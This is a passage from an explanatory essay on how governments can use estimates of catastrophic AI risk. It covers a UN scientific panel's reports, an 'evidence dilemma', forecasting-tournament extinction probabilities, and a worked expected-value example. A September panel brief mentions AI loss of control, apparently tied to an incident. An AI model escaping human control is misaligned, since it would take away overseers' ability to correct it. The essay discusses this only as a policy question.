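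The United Nations' 40-member scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026. Its co-chair Maria Ressa said that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). A specific probability of extinction would probably not qualify. The other co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, who also led the International AI Safety Report, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm (The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*). That statement is true for any risk above zero, so it can't help a government choose between a cheap precaution and an expensive one.

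The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* reports that the panel also described an "evidence dilemma", in which it may be too late to act by the time governments have evidence. In September the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face incident. The brief was a response to an event that people could examine, rather than to an estimate. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief does not predict severe loss of control, but the panel doesn't take the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

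### Thresholds, rankings and investigations

How accurate a risk estimate must be depends on how a government uses it, and setting a threshold requires the most accuracy. If a law halted the training of larger models once the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 exceeded 1%, the experts' median of 3% in the 2022 tournament would trigger it, but the superforecasters' 0.38% would not. Rewording the question might also move an estimate across the threshold.

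Existing thresholds for AI mostly avoid this problem by using more directly observable measures, such as a model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it. But Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody has an established way to validate a developer's decision about how much risk is acceptable before release. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay added that a threshold depends on the level of risk, while a government needs to know how much a policy would change that risk. That requires a baseline without safety measures, which is hard to define for AI because companies try to make their products controllable anyway.

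Ranking risks requires less accurate probabilities, because an error that affects every risk equally leaves the order unchanged. When a new question format lowered the public's estimates of extinction risk, the median for AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, but its share of the median for extinction from any cause only rose from 40% to 50%. These shares are rough, but they stayed similar while the absolute estimates changed too much to be useful.

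Rankings are still vulnerable to errors that affect only one risk, such as the tendency of people who work on AI to overestimate its importance. Asking several kinds of people the same questions helps. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance that a catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity, first from any source and then directly from AI. Even a correct ranking wouldn't be enough to decide how to divide a budget, because the largest risk may not be the one that money can reduce most.

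A risk estimate needs the least support when it is used only to prompt an investigation. It has to be plausible enough to make investigating worthwhile, and it needs an argument behind it, since anyone can make up a probability, even for an alien invasion. In the invented example above, suppose a government thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. If it has to choose at once, halting development has the higher expected benefit, at 2,025 units. If research could first show which figure was right, the government would choose incident reporting at 0.1% and a halt at 10%, for an average benefit of 2,253 units. Knowing the right figure would therefore be worth 228 units, almost half the cost of the halt. Real research would settle much less, but the calculation shows why disagreement can be a reason to investigate. A government that was already certain the risk was 0.1% would gain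 nothing from the research.
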